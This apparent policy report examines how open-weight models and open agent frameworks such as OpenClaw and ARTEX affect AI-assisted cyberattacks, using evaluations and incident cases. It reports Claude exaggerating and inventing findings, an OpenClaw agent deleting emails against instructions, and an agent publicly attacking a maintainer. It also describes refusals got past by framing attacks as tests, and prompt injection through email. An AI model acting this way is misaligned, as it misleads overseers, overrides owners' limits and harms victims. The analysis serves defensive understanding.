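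| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Type of test | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several hacking tests | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |

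In internal tests covering most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. GLM-5.2 was further behind when carrying out a whole attack on a network than when solving short tasks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. If the problem was sustaining a plan, a better harness could narrow the gap without new weights.

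A gap of a few months can still be a large gap in ability, because the best closed models improved abruptly in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best closed models managed to run code of their own choice for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

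Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes mention earlier successes only by four closed models. If one in ten is the true rate and attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Both assumptions are shaky, since ten attempts are very few and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, the models in OpenAI's 2025 study could not get through even the easy networks without hints. The networks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the change within a year is obvious.

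The institutes published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They noted that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights. A government test before release can therefore give defenders some warning even if the developer releases the model anyway. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after the weights, and Z.ai had published no hacking or safeguard results of its own for that model.

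Unlike OpenAI, neither institute trained the models to be more dangerous. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, and AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance. Their figures are therefore closer to a minimum than a worst case, although refusals hardly affected the hacking results. The figures also provide little evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did, but it measured how willingly and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

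A commercial test in November 2026 found a smaller gap between open and closed models. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, the evaluation company Vals ran models against two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals, and a restricted-access OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get through one company to reach another, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's model met 27. As in AISI's tests, the closed model's advantage was clearer on the longer task. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so a fixed budget would allow many more attempts with DeepSeek.

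Closed models have improved again. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the start easier than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks a better harness could improve the results.

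If open models stay six or seven months behind, people will be able to download something similar during 2027. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but healthcare organisations take more than twice that long, on average, to install software patches.

### Renting, stealing or downloading a model

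Attackers can buy access to better closed models instead of using open ones, but suppliers can close accounts they catch attackers using, and heavy use is expensive. In its September 2026 threat report, Google called the cost of powerful computing and access to the best models "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

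Open weights are free to access, but running them still costs money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. An attacker who wants to run such a model privately has to buy, rent or steal a large amount of hardware.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group thought to have links to China, of installing an open-weight model on cloud systems it had already broken into. This would have let the group use its victims' computing power without any AI company seeing its prompts. UNC6508 had previously stayed inside some research networks for more than a year, so secrecy may matter more to it than having the best model. However, victims may notice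 unexplained use of their processors.

Other attackers steal access to closed models. Google's November 2026 report describes attackers who broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran up AI charges of more than $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, $1 million in total. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that in one case a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the stolen credentials.

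Some thieves resell stolen access to models through underground shops. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* explains that these shops send customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials, so the service can continue if one account is lost. They charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, and some also offer models with safeguards disabled.

Underground shops do not always charge less than the developers' advertised prices. At those advertised prices, AISI's figures show that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same number of tokens would cost between $10 and $2,500 from an underground shop. The comparison is rough, because the shops sell many different models and may count tokens differently. But it suggests that some buyers are paying for anonymity or for a model they could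 not otherwise get, and that an attacker who only wants cheap tokens is better off with an open model.

Attackers still seem to want closed models. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese account of Google's September report, says that the average black-market price of AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Demand was strongest for commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and for coding agents. Buyers probably wouldn't keep paying more for closed models if open ones served them just as well. But some buyers may only want cheap access for ordinary work, so prices are weak evidence of what attackers need.

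An attacker who needs a strong model for a day or two is often better off stealing access to one, and another open model of ordinary quality adds almost nothing. Such a model adds more for an attacker who wants to work unseen for months, or to retrain the model freely as OpenAI's imagined attacker did. A stolen account is poorly suited to either aim, because the supplier can still see the requests and the owner will eventually notice the bill. Even for these attackers, a new release matters mainly if it is more capable than the open models they already have or runs on cheaper hardware. Kimi K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2 on the institutes' tests, so its release probably added more to the risk of hacking than the release of gpt-oss did in 2025.

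## Intrusions without a ready-made open attack framework

Attackers can steal, rent or download a model, and they have a similar choice of harnesses. Estimating the marginal risk of publishing an attack framework requires knowing what attackers would use without it. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence, because investigators did not find a ready-made open attack framework behind any of them.

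In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a private harness around Anthropic's Claude. In spring 2026, a ransomware gang called Aur0ra used Cursor, a commercial coding agent. That summer, someone attacked government systems in Taiwan with two free general-purpose agents. In November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, a multi-model system that its operator apparently built privately.

| Case | Models | Harness | Other tools |
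|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Private, built around Claude Code | Common security tools (open) |
| Aur0ra, spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | Cursor (commercial) | Existing hacking tools (openness not reported) |
| Taiwan, summer 2026 | Unknown | Hermes and OpenClaw (open), with private additions | Not reported in detail |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Several, some from suppliers and some run locally | Apparently private | Attack scripts (origin not reported) |

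Most of the figures for these cases come from companies that sell AI models or security services. These companies see evidence that nobody else has, but they also benefit when an attack sounds new and alarming.

### A private harness around Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

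The group's harness used Claude to split each attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to Claude sub-agents. The operators also posed as employees of security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for a flaw, broke in, collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The harness kept records throughout, so a campaign could continue over several days.

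Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own engineers mainly worked on connecting these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol. The group built its own hacking harness, although public ones already existed and CyAgent had been available for about a year. Anthropic does not explain why. Secrecy may be one reason. According to Help Net Security, Google finds that the published attack frameworks leave traces that make them easier to detect.

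Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to start an attack, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

If people did only 10% to 20% of the work and their time was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions as they could by hand. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic gives no figures for what this group achieved before it used AI, so it is impossible to say how many of the intrusions would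 have happened without AI.

### A commercial coding agent

Aur0ra apparently had no harness of its own and used Cursor, a coding tool for software developers. Gambit Security, a company in Tel Aviv, found a server that the gang had accidentally left open to the internet. It held 28 chat sessions between Cursor's agent and one or more of the hackers. Reuters reviewed parts of these logs, according to its report in Business Standard. Gambit says the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less capable than Anthropic's best models.

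The hackers directed the agent with short commands, for example to find working passwords, and told it that the attack was a simulation. Gambit counted hundreds of malicious operations. The agent refused a handful of times, but the hackers almost always got around this by starting a new conversation and repeating that it was a test. OODA Loop compares the exchanges in the logs to a junior intruder working with a senior engineer on call.

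Reuters says the hackers broke into at least seven companies and identified six, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Louisiana title insurer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* gives Gambit's count of ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026, and adds that the agent did not always succeed. Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins, or whether the hackers stole data and demanded money every time. At least one victim appeared on the gang's leak site, which usually means the hackers tried and failed to get a ransom.

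Gambit's director of threat intelligence informally estimated that the agent probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. If that is right, a gang able to attack ten companies in a given period could attack 13 to 15 with the agent's help. That is far below the fivefold to tenfold gain that Anthropic's figures would allow. The two estimates measure different things, but a smaller gain makes sense for Aur0ra because its hackers had to keep telling the agent what to do next. A harness that works for hours without instructions saves much more of an attacker's time. Aur0ra managed without a published attack framework, but it might well have attacked more companies with one.

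### Two free agents against Taiwan

The Taiwan campaign became public in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported on research by Dream, an Israeli security company. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. The files showed that the operator had combined Hermes and OpenClaw, two agents that anyone can download. Their developers made them for general multi-step work, not hacking.

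The operator also added their own software. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes decision engines that could coordinate up to eight sub-agents at once. These used Bayesian methods to rank possible ways in and re-rank them as new evidence arrived. When one way in failed, the system could send another agent to search the internet for an alternative. Dream's post, which CyberScoop quotes, describes separate research sessions in which the system searched security publications for techniques that suited the target.

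SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the campaign ran in 12 waves over about four days in early July. According to Dream, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

It is less clear what happened next. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the operation moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the attacker expanded the operation to such organisations, which could include failed attempts.

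Accounts also differ on how much of the work people did. Several headlines called the attack fully autonomous, while Dream called it "near-autonomous". Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against government bodies, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it described a hybrid of manual work and help from agents such as OpenClaw. Dream worked from the operator's files and the ministry from its own investigation, so each may have missed part of the attack. None of the accounts includes an estimate of how many hours people spent on it.

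The ministry's statement does not confirm Dream's figures either. Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI cinesi attaccano agenzie governative di Taiwan*, an Italian account, reports that the ministry said the attacks began on 20 July and did no serious damage. Dream described four days at the start of July. The two may have described different attacks, or the ministry may have counted from the day it noticed them. Dream did not name the victim. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that a Financial Times source identified it as Taiwan.

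Dream could not determine which model ran the agents. TechRadar wrote that the attack used eight open-source models, but it probably confused these with the eight sub-agents. The operator told the model that the attack was an authorised penetration test, which would have been unnecessary if the model no longer refused any requests. The model could have been a closed one or an open one with its safeguards still in place. The case therefore shows that attackers used open harnesses, but gives no evidence about open weights.

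A column in SC Media is partly right that the attack changes how easily such tools can spread, because the operator needed only two free frameworks and enough code to coordinate them. The frameworks spared the operator from writing the basic machinery for running agents, but someone still had to adapt them for hacking. The published accounts give no details of how long this took or how much of it an AI model wrote. A group that could make those changes had little need for a published attack framework, but it still depended on other people's published code.

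### A system that turns repairs into attacks

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes exploit_agent, a system the company found on another exposed server. When the makers of popular web software announce a fix, exploit_agent automatically compares the code before and after, which can reveal where the flaw was. It tries to identify the flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it.

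Someone had to build the system and connect the models, but nobody had to approve each attack. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person involved. Help Net Security quotes a Russian-language comment in the settings that described the models' access keys as being for a "pilot", so this may have been an early trial. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that Russian comments are not reliable evidence of where the operator came from.

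The server also contained data stolen from victims, and its records suggested that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations the operator had broken into, and did not link the stolen data to any particular exploit the system wrote. The operator may have stolen some or all of the data with more conventional attack scripts, such as password-guessing ones, which were also on the server.

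Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She called the case the first Google had identified in which an attacker used language models for every step up to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. That implies at least some successes, but Google has not published a success rate, and it could be low. In October 2026, after fixes were released for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online. Google blames language models for a flood of such exploits.

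The system tests each exploit by running it, so a failure wastes little more than tokens. A low success rate would therefore matter less to exploit_agent's operator than to the defenders who have to check these failed exploits by hand. Google also has a commercial interest in the case. Its short summary of the findings goes straight from the danger to a set of Google security products.

### What attackers would use instead

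Other attackers have put together similar systems. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to carry out an intrusion. According to CyberInsider, the attacker took under six hours to build and launch a large campaign to steal passwords and other credentials. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used a system of 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. Trend Micro reports that a group broke into six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026 with support from an AI agent. Google found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own attack framework, probably for espionage.

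Capable attackers can therefore build a harness, adapt a general-purpose one or subscribe to a commercial agent, so they do not need a published attack framework. Withholding one would probably not have prevented any of the four main cases.

A free framework can still save such attackers time. Google saw suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with published tools such as ARTEX and CAIRN, so even groups with money and skill seem to find them worth trying. In a hypothetical example, a group that spends six weeks building its own harness has 46 weeks left in the year for attacks. If it could download an equally good harness on the first day, it would have all 52 weeks, or 13% more. The advantage is smaller if building takes days, and it disappears in later years because the group already has its tool.

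A published framework is probably more useful to people who could not build a harness themselves, but the four cases contain little evidence about them. The group in Anthropic's case was well funded and professionally organised, and the operators in the Taiwan and exploit_agent cases could at least assemble a working multi-agent system. Investigators also see only people who got something running, so the cases leave out anyone who tried to build a harness and gave up.

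Many experts expect less skilled attackers to benefit. Anthropic concludes from its case that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out large attacks, and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, says that AI lets more people launch attacks. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lowers the barriers for ordinary criminals, although state-backed groups keep an edge in long, sophisticated operations. These expectations are reasonable, but a state-sponsored group's campaign is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

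The six-hour case is more relevant, because a coding chatbot seems to have supplied some of the skill needed to build a harness. But the attacker had already broken into a company's cloud systems, so they were not a beginner.

Aur0ra is probably the closest of the four to an attacker who cannot build a harness, because it managed with a product that anyone can buy. Its hackers still knew what to ask for and what to do with the access they gained. A beginner with the same subscription might not know that an administrator's account is worth looking for. An attack framework could supply some of that knowledge by choosing the next step itself. The marginal risk for beginners is how much more they could do with such a framework than with a coding agent they have to direct, which none of these cases measures.

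### What a supplier can stop

After detecting the 2025 campaign, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. By then the group had already broken into several organisations, and there was evidence that it had passed some of its access to other teams. Banning an account stops the model's work but does not remove an intruder from a network. SecurityBrief US reports that Google has also disabled accounts and other assets to disrupt several AI-assisted campaigns.

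A supplier first has to notice the attack. Aur0ra used Cursor for more than six weeks, and Gambit made the activity public after finding the exposed server. The published accounts do not mention any action by Cursor or Anthropic, and neither company answered Reuters. Cursor, which supplied the agent, and Anthropic, which supplied the model, could both in principle have seen signs of the attack, but having two suppliers may also make it less clear who should act.

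Refusals and bans also have less effect when the attacker can switch to another model. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's AI incident database, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran DeepSeek in the Hermes framework, while Western AI services refused to help with attacks. It is unclear from the summary whether the hacker ran the model privately or used DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but it could still close an account on its own service.

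No supplier can switch off a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. The operator of exploit_agent had access to local models as well as models from outside suppliers, so the local ones would still work if the suppliers cancelled the operator's keys. The system might then find fewer flaws or write worse exploits, but it is hard to tell how much worse it would perform because Google has not said which models did which jobs.

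Local models also make attacks harder to study. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because it could see the requests to Claude. Gambit, Dream and Google all relied on files that the operators had left exposed. An attacker who runs a local model and secures their server avoids both kinds of discovery, so the public record probably overrepresents careless attackers. Defenders can still detect careful attackers on the target's network, but may not be able to tell which model or harness the attackers used.

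## OpenClaw: a general-purpose agent published for everyone

OpenClaw, one of the two free AI agents behind the Taiwan campaign, is a personal assistant that anyone can download. It connects a language model of the user's choice to their files, accounts and messages, and acts on the user's behalf. Some attackers have used it for hacking, but much of the reported harm came from ordinary owners who set it up badly or let it act unsupervised toward other people, and from criminals who targeted those owners.

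### How OpenClaw works

The user installs OpenClaw on a computer they control and connects it to a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* explains that the model can be a closed one such as Claude or an open-weight one running on the user's own machine. The user sends requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and OpenClaw runs the model in the same kind of loop as Anthropic's research system.

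OpenClaw has access to far more than that research system does, though. According to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, it can read and change files, run commands, manage email and calendars, and browse the web. It also keeps a memory between conversations, so it can use old instructions and personal details in new tasks.

Users add abilities by installing skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts. The agent reads the descriptions of its installed skills, picks one that suits the request and follows it. Much of a skill is plain language, so writing a simple one takes little programming. People share skills on ClawHub, the project's marketplace. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that it held more than 5,700 skills from outside authors.

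The agent can choose its own skills. *VeriGrey* (2026), which introduces a method for finding weaknesses in agents, notes that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets an agent search for new skills and add them as needed. An owner who installs this skill may not know whose instructions the agent is following.

### From hobby project to mass adoption

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot, after Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, then OpenClaw three days later because he didn't like how Moltbot sounded. In February he joined OpenAI and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. By 2 March, users of the code-hosting site GitHub had forked the project 47,700 times.

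Governments and companies could not agree on how to respond to OpenClaw. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments announced plans to build an industry around it. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared it to a virus, but by May Microsoft was testing its own desktop software based on OpenClaw.

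### Deliberate misuse

Google reported in May 2026 that attackers were trying out OpenClaw and another agent tool, OneClaw, on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. It inferred that they wanted to make their attack code more reliable before using it on real targets.

In September, Google described an exposed server that held a folder with OpenClaw's name alongside notes on finding security flaws. The server soon became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. The folder suggests that the operator used OpenClaw, but Help Net Security's account does not establish what OpenClaw did there or whether it stole any of the secrets. The Taiwan files are better evidence because they show an operator building an attack system on top of OpenClaw.

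None of this shows how much OpenClaw added, since capable attackers have other harnesses. OpenClaw also lacks specialist attack knowledge, which someone has to supply.

A skill file is one way to give a model expert guidance. Google saw attackers experimenting with a published skill for Claude Code that draws on more than 85,000 real flaws collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The skill is meant to make the model analyse code more like an experienced specialist. Google does not say how much it helped, and a newer model's training may already cover most of a ten-year-old collection. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* adds that the attacker in the six-hour password theft used prewritten instruction files to tell agents how to carry out each part of the campaign.

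Attackers may have less need for a personal assistant now that they can download frameworks built for attack testing. These frameworks are the open tools highlighted in ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli account of Google's November report.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

An agent's owner can cause trouble without meaning to. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* describes people setting agents to search open-source projects for flaws and send reports automatically. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. Many senders cannot answer questions about the flaws they reported, so maintainers have to work out alone whether the flaws are real.

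Robinson estimated that a report takes two to eight hours to check. At that rate, 100 reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work, usually for a volunteer. If only 5 of the 100 were genuine, the project would need 40 to 160 hours of checking to find each real flaw, while the sender might have spent a few dollars on tokens.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. OpenClaw did not exist for most of that year, so it could not have caused the problem. It made the problem worse because a person no longer had to copy a chatbot's answer into a report and send it. Stenberg ended curl's rewards for security reports and stopped accepting reports for a month. Other projects ban anyone who sends bad AI-written reports.

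Rejecting an agent's work can also lead to public criticism. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting tool Matplotlib, turned down an agent's submission because the project did not accept submissions from agents. The agent then reportedly published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "ego and insecurity", and apologised the next day. It is unclear how much a person was involved in either post.

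Maintainers who refused all automated reports would miss some useful ones. According to Axios, an agent from the security company Aisle found three flaws in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption. But a maintainer often can't tell a useful report from a worthless one without investigating it.

### Exposed installations

Owners have done themselves a good deal of damage. TechTarget reports that the security company Bitsight found 679 OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February, almost 47 times as many in 12 days. Reachable installations are not necessarily open to anyone. However, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), the security journalist Brian Krebs reported in March on a smaller but more serious group of hundreds of administrative pages that were leaking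 complete configuration files, including the keys to their owners' other accounts.

An attacker found an exposed agent dashboard at METR, an AI research organisation, and got the key to its model account by asking the agent for it. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, spending credits that METR valued at about $600,000. Biometric Update's report does not name the agent software, so this may not have been OpenClaw, but the same mistake is possible with any agent that holds its own keys.

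Keeping the dashboard private does not protect the agent from malicious instructions in the material it reads. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* borrows a test from the programmer Simon Willison, under which an agent is in danger if it reads material from strangers, has access to private data and can send messages out. An agent that handles email meets all three conditions. A stranger can email it hidden instructions, and the agent may treat them as the owner's and forward private files, an attack known as prompt injection. Running the agent on a separate machine limits what it can reach, but it still needs access to its owner's email to help with it.

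The agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to wait for confirmation before acting on the contents of an inbox. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

Some OpenClaw installations are exposed partly because users host the software themselves. Thousands of people each configure their own installation, and any of them could leave its administrative page open. A company that runs an agent as a closed service configures the servers itself, so its customers can't make this mistake. If the company made it, however, all its customers would be affected.

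### Malicious skills

Anyone can upload a skill, and an installed skill may be able to do whatever the agent can do. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites records of 335 malicious skills on ClawHub, often with professional documentation and harmless-looking names. A high ranking doesn't show that a skill is safe either. Cisco's security team tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which bad actors had pushed to the top of the rankings, and found that it sent out users' data without their knowledge. That account comes from a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for IT professionals.

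The largest count comes from the security company ESET, which examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that during the first half of 2026, the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number of suspicious skills rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000.

The 3,000 malicious skills are about one in 300 of the 900,000 total. Palmer does not give the total at the start of the period, so the malicious share may have risen by much less than fivefold, or even fallen. The count also combines skills that criminals plant for ordinary users to install by mistake with skills they offer openly to fellow attackers. Only the first kind targets the people who install it. One set of tools had elements of both. It offered genuine security-testing features but could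 also steal passwords and keep privileged access to a system.

Criminals have long done the same with browser extensions and phone apps, as ESET points out. A malicious skill can do more damage because the agent already has permission to make purchases and send data, and may follow the skill's instructions without showing them to its owner.

### When the component itself is poisoned

A popular component attracts attackers because it runs inside many organisations and often has access to their keys. In March 2026, a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780 compromised LiteLLM, a free connector that lets one program use models from several suppliers. The group put password-stealing code into this and other published projects, then worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from the stolen credentials.

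In November, someone did much the same to Agent Framework, Microsoft's free toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious releases on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. The added code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. It collected passwords and keys, and requested new ones from cloud services. The toolkit kept working normally, so developers had little reason to suspect anything.

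PyPI blocked the attacker's first release after 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded a second, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. TechRadar estimated around 150 downloads based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour, though that rate would give about 190 over the combined 39 minutes. Nobody has published the true number, and one download by a company's build system could matter more than a hundred by hobbyists. Anyone who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided both of the attacker's uploads.

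The attacker did not need the source code to be public. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* reports that both releases came from Microsoft's genuine publisher account, so checking the name would not have helped. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, cites a report of unauthorised access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. An attacker with the same control over a closed product could send its customers a compromised update. In 2020, hackers put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' closed network-management software, and thousands of customers installed them.

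Openness probably made the Microsoft attack easier to catch. Anyone can download a PyPI package and compare it with the previous version, and three security companies independent of Microsoft identified and analysed the malicious code. The SolarWinds code went unnoticed for months, although those hackers also hid it much more carefully. Outsiders can inspect a closed program if they have a copy, but this takes longer, and they can't inspect software that runs only on the supplier's servers.

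Exposure is harder to compare between open and closed releases. A public package can reach people its publisher doesn't know about and so cannot warn. The operator of a closed service can contact its customers, but can also deliver a bad update to all of them at once. A fix to OpenClaw doesn't reach its forks until their owners add it, though many of the 47,700 forks are probably unused.

Microsoft responded by making some repositories private while it investigated. ETN's Finnish report *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* says that in late November the company still could not say when the toolkit's code would be public again. It also mentions a similar attack on another Microsoft package in May.

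### Benefits and repairs

People use OpenClaw to sort email, arrange meetings, summarise documents and find potential customers. TechTarget adds that an organisation running its own agent can in theory keep control of its data. Full control also requires running the model locally. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, says people appear to be getting value from OpenClaw, but has restricted it on its own managed systems. These accounts of its benefits are impressions and include no measurements of time or money saved.

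The benefit to researchers is easier to demonstrate. VeriGrey could test the agent itself, whereas ordinary scanners check only individual skills. Another study tested six OpenClaw-type agents with various models and found significant weaknesses in all of them. AISLE, the company that found the OpenSSL flaws, also reports flaws in OpenClaw and says it is the leading source of such reports.

Outsiders have also built protections. Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a free add-on that runs 55 checks on an OpenClaw installation. Its developers wrote part of it as ordinary code because a hidden instruction in an email might cause the model to ignore safety rules written as a skill. Nvidia's NemoClaw restricts access to files and network connections at a layer below the agent, so the limits do not depend on the model following its rules.

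An OpenClaw release in February fixed more than 40 flaws, according to the personal blog post *openclaw security update*. In September, the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 more, two of them serious and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of OpenClaw's own announcement, reports that the project fixed everything it could act on. In some cases, OpenClaw had checked permission at the start of a long task and continued after the owner withdrew it. This fault matters much more in an agent than in a chatbot.

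ClawHub now scans every published skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. Google calls this an essential layer of defence but gives no figures for what the scans have caught. ClawHub also publishes results from its own scanner. One results page, *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), states that this scanner does not run the skill, so it could miss harmful behaviour that appears only in use.

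It is therefore hard to say how much safer users are. The counts of repaired flaws don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. The number of malicious skills ESET found rose in the same months that ClawHub introduced scanning, but ESET looked at many repositories, and better detection would also raise the count.

Some risky defaults also remain. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, does not automatically isolate untrusted code or encrypt the passwords it stores. It is also easier to install, which brings in more people who cannot use a command line. One of the project's maintainers warned early in 2026 that such people should not run OpenClaw.

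## ARTEX: a published attack framework in use

ARTEX was built for penetration testing, so unlike OpenClaw, it needs no adapting for hacking. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, defence companies, healthcare organisations and others.

Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), Microsoft saw them use it from August to search GitHub for passwords and keys that developers had published by mistake. On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike linked it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX's author withdrew the code the next day, but copies kept circulating. By late November, Microsoft had named six groups that used ARTEX,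 four linked to China and two to North Korea. One of them, Salt Typhoon, had earlier broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

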